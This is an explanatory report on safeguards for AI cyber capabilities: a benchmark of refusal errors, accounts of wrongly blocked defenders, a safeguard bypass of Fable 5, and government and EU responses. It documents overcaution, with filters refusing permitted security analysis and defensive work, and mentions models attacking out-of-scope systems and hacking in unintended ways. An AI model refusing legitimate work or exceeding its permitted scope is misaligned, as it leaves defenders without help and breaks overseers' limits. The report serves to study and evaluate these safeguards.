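*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in ten recent models. The researchers, from two American universities and the security company depthfirst, collected 430 known flaws from real software and hacking puzzles. They made three separate requests about each flaw, 1,290 in all. They asked the model to find and explain a flaw in the source code, to produce a "proof of concept" (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to produce a full exploit.

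Proofs of concept are the hardest to classify because they range from code that only crashes a program to a nearly complete exploit. Three security experts rated each one on a four-level scale by how much work it would leave for an attacker. The researchers tested the scale by giving finished proofs to two open-weight models and asking for exploits. With proofs from the top level, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27.

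For their main results, the researchers counted all 430 requests for analysis and the 157 proofs in the lower two levels as safe. They counted the other 273 proofs and all 430 exploits as risky. The table compares some of the models with a rule that allows every request for analysis and refuses everything else.

| | Safe requests refused | Risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 26.7% | 100% |
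| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.4% | 100% |
| Three open-weight models | Under 2% | Under 2% |

None of the ten models beat the simple rule on the researchers' combined measure of both errors. Astra came closest because it behaved almost exactly like the rule, refusing every proof of concept and only five requests for analysis. Five of the seven closed models refused all the proofs, from harmless crashes to near-finished exploits. The other two distinguished poorly between lower-risk and higher-risk proofs. Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the lower-risk ones but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused few of either.

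Some of these refusals reflect policy rather than error. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict exploit work to verified users, and a developer might reasonably restrict all proofs of concept too. The refusals of analysis are harder to defend, because Anthropic says the model should search source code for flaws without special approval, yet Opus 5.5 must have refused nearly half of the 430 requests for analysis. However, the researchers also counted cases in which a weaker Claude model took over, so a refusal in this test did not always leave the user without help.

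Whether a proof is safe or risky is partly a matter of opinion, and any two of the experts agreed about 82% of the time. The benchmark also treats every exploit request as one that a model should refuse, so blocking an authorised penetration tester earns full credit. It can show whether a model distinguishes dangerous material from harmless material, but not whether a safeguard distinguishes defenders from attackers.

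Separate filters, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. This is encouraging for defenders because a developer can adjust a filter without training a new model. Nearly all of Astra's refusals were immediate, while Opus 4.8 used an average of almost 250,000 tokens before a refusal. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left behind a working proof or exploit when it was blocked.

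The researchers also added explanations of who was asking and why. Of the five models they tested this way, three changed little, one refused more of the safe requests, and one refused fewer of the risky ones. This supports Linder and colleagues' advice not to rely on what users say about themselves.

### What developers say about wrong blocks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to block some "likely benign" requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find the result frustrating.

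The best-known figure on Fable 5's safeguards is that the model hands over to a weaker one in fewer than 5% of sessions, as the security publication CSO reported in June. This figure includes correct blocks and covers other subjects such as biology, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom don't work in security.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends releasing Fable 5 with the blocks. He argues that users who complain are comparing it with a version Anthropic was never going to release to them, and that without the blocks they would have had the weaker Opus all the time instead of about 5% of the time. This is a good argument for a programmer who occasionally triggers a block, but a poor one for a security team, which may get the weaker model for most of its work.

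Anthropic relaxed the checks in September with Fable 5.1, and told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the earlier interventions may have been correct. Part of the drop also probably comes from the decision to let everyone search source code for flaws, which changed what the classifiers were supposed to block.

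In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught every example in a set of harmful requests. They blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic used another AI model to decide which real sessions were purely defensive, so that model's mistakes could affect the result for defensive coding. Catching every example in Anthropic's own set is also weak evidence that the classifiers would catch harmful requests the company did not think of.

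OpenAI's figures show more about how Astra handles harmful requests than about how often it wrongly blocks legitimate ones. Fortune reports that Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one cyber test, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither number shows how often Astra refuses defenders. OpenAI says Astra improves on both kinds of error, but that claim covers all harmful requests, not cyber requests specifically. According to Axios, OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but if a company has connected its own software to the model, the task stops.

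*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) independently tested how well safeguards resist deliberate circumvention and found that protection varies greatly between companies and between areas of risk.

### Accounts from people who were blocked

In November, a software developer asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. It found one that he could fix with a single line, but then the safeguards stopped the work and referred him to the verification programme. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test their own systems, but a filter can't detect who owns a project.

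Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had a similar experience in June. He told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response among the benign uses it does not mean to block.

Frontier models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work while it was responding to the July break-in by OpenAI's models, according to Saebo and colleagues. The company switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. A defender in the middle of an attack can't wait two days for a decision on verified access, and requests that include malware or stolen credentials tend to trigger filters.

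Verification can be quick. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) says that Opus 5.5's safeguards interrupted him in September during a session in which he was doing nothing offensive. He applied for verified access and got it the same day. He had plenty of public evidence, including a technical blog he has kept since 2003, so a newcomer might wait longer. He thinks Anthropic is right to have the blocks and would have worried if there were none.

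These accounts show that safeguards wrongly block competent people doing ordinary work, but not how often, because people who have no trouble rarely write about it. The November post collected more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News, which suggests that many readers cared about the subject but not that they had had the same experience. Its author did not say which Claude model he was using. Blocked users also can't see how many attackers the same filter stopped.

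Some sources also have a commercial interest. Joseph Perla told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company routes requests between models, so it benefits when customers use several.

### If attackers can use another model

The most serious objection to strict blocks is that attackers will use a model without them. In CyberDualEval, the three open-weight models almost never refused, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests that the researchers could check. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, while AISI puts the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

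Anthropic has used a version of this argument itself. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several flaws despite its safeguards. In Anthropic's later tests, the weaker Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, which stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more ordinary coding. If Anthropic's tests were right, the new classifier hindered legitimate users and kept very little from attackers. The company had an interest in playing down the incident, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

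The argument is weaker for the most difficult work. CyberDualEval uses published flaws and, for proofs and exploits, gives the model a description of each. Finding and exploiting a new flaw in a well-defended browser is much harder, and the open-weight Kimi K3 never achieved code execution on ExploitBench. Attackers have also gone to some trouble to use closed models. The criminal who attacked AI companies to get access to an unreleased Claude model would have had little reason to do so if a free model were just as good.

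Blocks on the hardest tasks therefore probably delay attackers by some months. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime. As another invented example, suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and attackers get a similar model five months later. If defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, 590 will be left when the attackers catch up. If they fix 30% a month, only 168 will be left. Mozilla has fixed flaws at about the faster rate or better, while many open-source projects have been slower than either.

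The delay also recurs with each new generation of models. While it lasts, attackers who depend on open-weight models stay some months behind defenders who can use the best closed ones. But when safeguards block those defenders from using the stronger model, the defenders lose some of the time the safeguards were meant to give them.

Defenders who move to an open-weight model may get worse results. In June, after a government order had made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone, about 100 security leaders argued that its loss weakened defenders while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 took its place (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). That order removed the model completely, so its effects were more severe than those of a filter.

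They also lose the developer's monitoring, which can protect honest users from their own tools. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, most of the people who used a DeepSeek model attacked systems outside the permitted area. A developer monitoring the model might have stopped some of those attempts. But a company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to share its security weaknesses with anyone, and Cornelißen thinks this can make an open model the better choice for sensitive work.

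A block is therefore most useful when no freely available model can do the same task, and it becomes harder to justify as other models catch up. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 is to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to let it find and fix the rest. But a classifier has to decide whether to block a request before anyone knows what the model will find, so Anthropic has to guess how hard the flaw will be to find. It also has to keep testing its competitors' models, because a block that is reasonable today may only drive defenders away six months later.

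## Government orders, rules and access

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves when to release a model and who could use its cyber capabilities. That month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a model's general release. No federal law provided for licensing AI models, so in Anthropic's case the government used export controls. It has since relied mostly on voluntary commitments. The European Union has binding rules and can fine developers that break them.

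### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

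The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the specific danger. Anthropic learned that the government was worried about the method Amazon researchers had found to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, objected that the company had received only verbal evidence and that the flaws the model had identified were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report.

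The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company can be slow to deal with a report that turns out to be unimportant. The bypass may not have been the only concern. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

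### A new use of export law

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

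The department often sends private letters of this kind to companies that export chip technology to China. But the letter to Anthropic was new in several ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although it had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. Congress was already considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

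One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Four House members, two from each party, also questioned the order in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the legally required consultation process, tested rival models against the same standard, and given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

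On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained the stricter classifier that blocked Amazon's technique, but Lutnick also wanted promises. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic has also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power for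 research. These commitments cover far more than the repair of one safeguard, so they give the government influence that continues after the 18-day order.

The dispute was harder to resolve because nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on four questions:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
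- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first question. A scale like this could help a government explain why it acted against one model and not another, but governments would not have to use it.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol

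On the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to only about 20 companies, a limit the US government had requested. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent the White House the names of proposed customers and received feedback, but that the company could not explain how officials made their decisions.

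OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this arrangement keeps the best tools from defenders and from partners in other countries. OpenAI accepted it as a temporary step because it thought this was the fastest way to a wider release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The public got access on 9 July, after 13 days.

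Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) describes this as a green light from the government. A White House official disputed that, saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and required no permission. That was formally true, but the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market at about 90 minutes' notice, so OpenAI would have run a considerable risk by refusing.

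### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

The White House official was referring to an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. The order rules out mandatory licensing of AI models and calls for a voluntary process for testing them. The White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others 60 days to design the process, so it did not exist when OpenAI launched Sol.

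According to a summary by the blogger Goryachev, the resulting framework lets developers submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release. A classified assessment of cyber skills determines which models it covers. Companies that take part must meet confidentiality and security requirements, and the government protects their intellectual property in return. Classifying the assessment makes sense if publishing it would reveal methods of attack, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat competing developers equally.

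The June order also led to a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services share the vulnerabilities they discover. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that one aim is to avoid duplicating work. This could save a lot of effort because different searchers often find the same flaws.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas including cybersecurity. They must also make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".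 An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board are supposed to check that these controls work.

The wording about unintended hacking fits the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed over the summer. The Accord covers deliberate hacking by customers in less detail. It does not set a level of cyber capability at which a company must restrict a model, or any rule about who may use one.

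In December the companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have its board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also write their own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company met a weak one.

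Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. For now, a company that ignores them risks damaging its reputation and losing the government's goodwill, which matters more since June.

### European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risk. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties also apply to open-weight models with systemic risk if their developers offer them in the EU.

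The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

"Cyber offence" is one of four risks that the Code requires every signatory to examine. The risk is that a model helps people carry out large and sophisticated attacks, for instance by making hacking much easier for beginners or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The developer first decides what level of risk it will accept, leaving a margin for error. It then tests the model, usually with the help of outside evaluators, and adds safeguards. If the remaining risk is too high, it must not release the model. Before a release, it sends a report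 with its evidence to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

After release, a developer must report serious incidents involving its model. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. Under the Act, its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the US order against Anthropic. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $33 billion, about what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion.

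The EU has published its duties and procedures in advance, an advantage over a private letter. But developers still choose their own thresholds under the Code, much as they do in their voluntary frameworks. The AI Office must judge whether those choices are reasonable, so it needs staff who understand offensive security as well as the developers do.

California's SB 53, the law at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it sets no cyber threshold of its own. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is little deterrent to a company with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue.

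### Governments that want the same skill

The US government also buys frontier AI. In May 2026 the Department of War agreed with eight leading companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Intelligence agencies reportedly used Mythos to look for flaws in their own classified systems.

Those uses are defensive, but spies and armed forces also break into other countries' computers. Suppose an agency uses a model to find a flaw in a program that runs in its own country's hospitals and in a foreign army's headquarters. If the agency tells the program's maker, the maker can fix the flaw, which makes the hospitals safer but closes a way into the headquarters. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, it can spy on the army, but criminals may find the same flaw and attack the hospitals. A government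 whose model finds hundreds of flaws faces this choice much more often.

When governments keep software flaws secret for their own use, the exploits can leak and cause serious damage, as the NSA's did in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but most of its decisions are secret. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Critics fear that the ministry passes them to intelligence agencies before a patch is ready.

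Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes the NSA's role in the new testing framework. Few other government bodies know as much about offensive hacking, so the choice is easy to defend. But an agency that tests a model before release could also use it to find software flaws before most defenders have access to the model. The NSA may also prefer to restrict a very capable model for longer than public safety requires, because wide access would help foreign targets fix their systems.

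If a civilian body with no spying role, such as CAISI, runs the tests, this conflict is smaller but remains, because the same government still decides what to do with the results. The EU's AI Act doesn't resolve the conflict either, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

A government can also regulate a company after having a dispute with it as a customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the June order deliberately singled the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against this. However, OpenAI kept its existing models and could prepare customers for a limited launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people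 were already using.

### Should a state control access?

The best argument for state control is that the victims of a cyberattack have no say in a developer's decision to release a model. A rule that covers every company also removes the fear that a careful developer will lose customers to a careless one. Governments also know things about foreign hackers that companies don't. CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared the most capable models to nuclear weapons.

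Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Even while protesting against the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected to how the government had used its power. The Commerce Department's spokesman instead pointed to how quickly officials had dealt with the problem. A legal process with hearings and published evidence would probably take longer than two weeks, which could be too long if attackers were already using a model. A law could allow both quick action and a fair process by letting officials suspend a model for a short, fixed period and requiring them to justify any extension.

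The nuclear comparison fails because states can control uranium much more easily than software. The Commerce Department could stop people from using Fable 5, but attackers could still download open-weight models, including one that Anthropic found could do everything in Amazon's report. Like a strict classifier, an order against a single American model therefore leaves attackers with alternatives, and it also takes the model away from defenders completely.

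Nationality is also a poor indicator of how dangerous a user is. The June order treated a Canadian nurse and a Russian intelligence officer the same, and it did not apply to American criminals. Verified access at least depends on what a user does and whether they have permission to do it.

Anthropic now reviews applications for Specialized Access, its highest tier, together with the US government. Officials may know whether a firm that wants to attack a copy of a power grid's control system works for the grid's owner. But joint review also gives a foreign government a say in whether a European firm gets the best tool for testing a European grid.

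### Allies and the "kill switch"

After the June suspension, some European lawmakers said that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI and argued that the EU should secure its own supply. Semafor reports that other allies were also frustrated by their new dependence on American decisions. The suspension also affected Americans, but they regained access first. The institutions on the list of 26 June were American, and after the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

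Dependence also affects how well allies can judge the danger for themselves. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. The order's terms barred all foreign nationals, with no exception for an allied government's testers.

European law is little help with this problem, because the Commission can keep an American model off the European market but cannot force an American company to supply one. Allies could build their own frontier models, which would be very expensive, or rely on open-weight models, which nobody can switch off once the allies have copies. But open-weight models would leave them some months behind on cyber tasks, and many of the best ones come from China. A treaty could guarantee allies access during a dispute, but the United States would have to give up some of the control it has recently begun to use.
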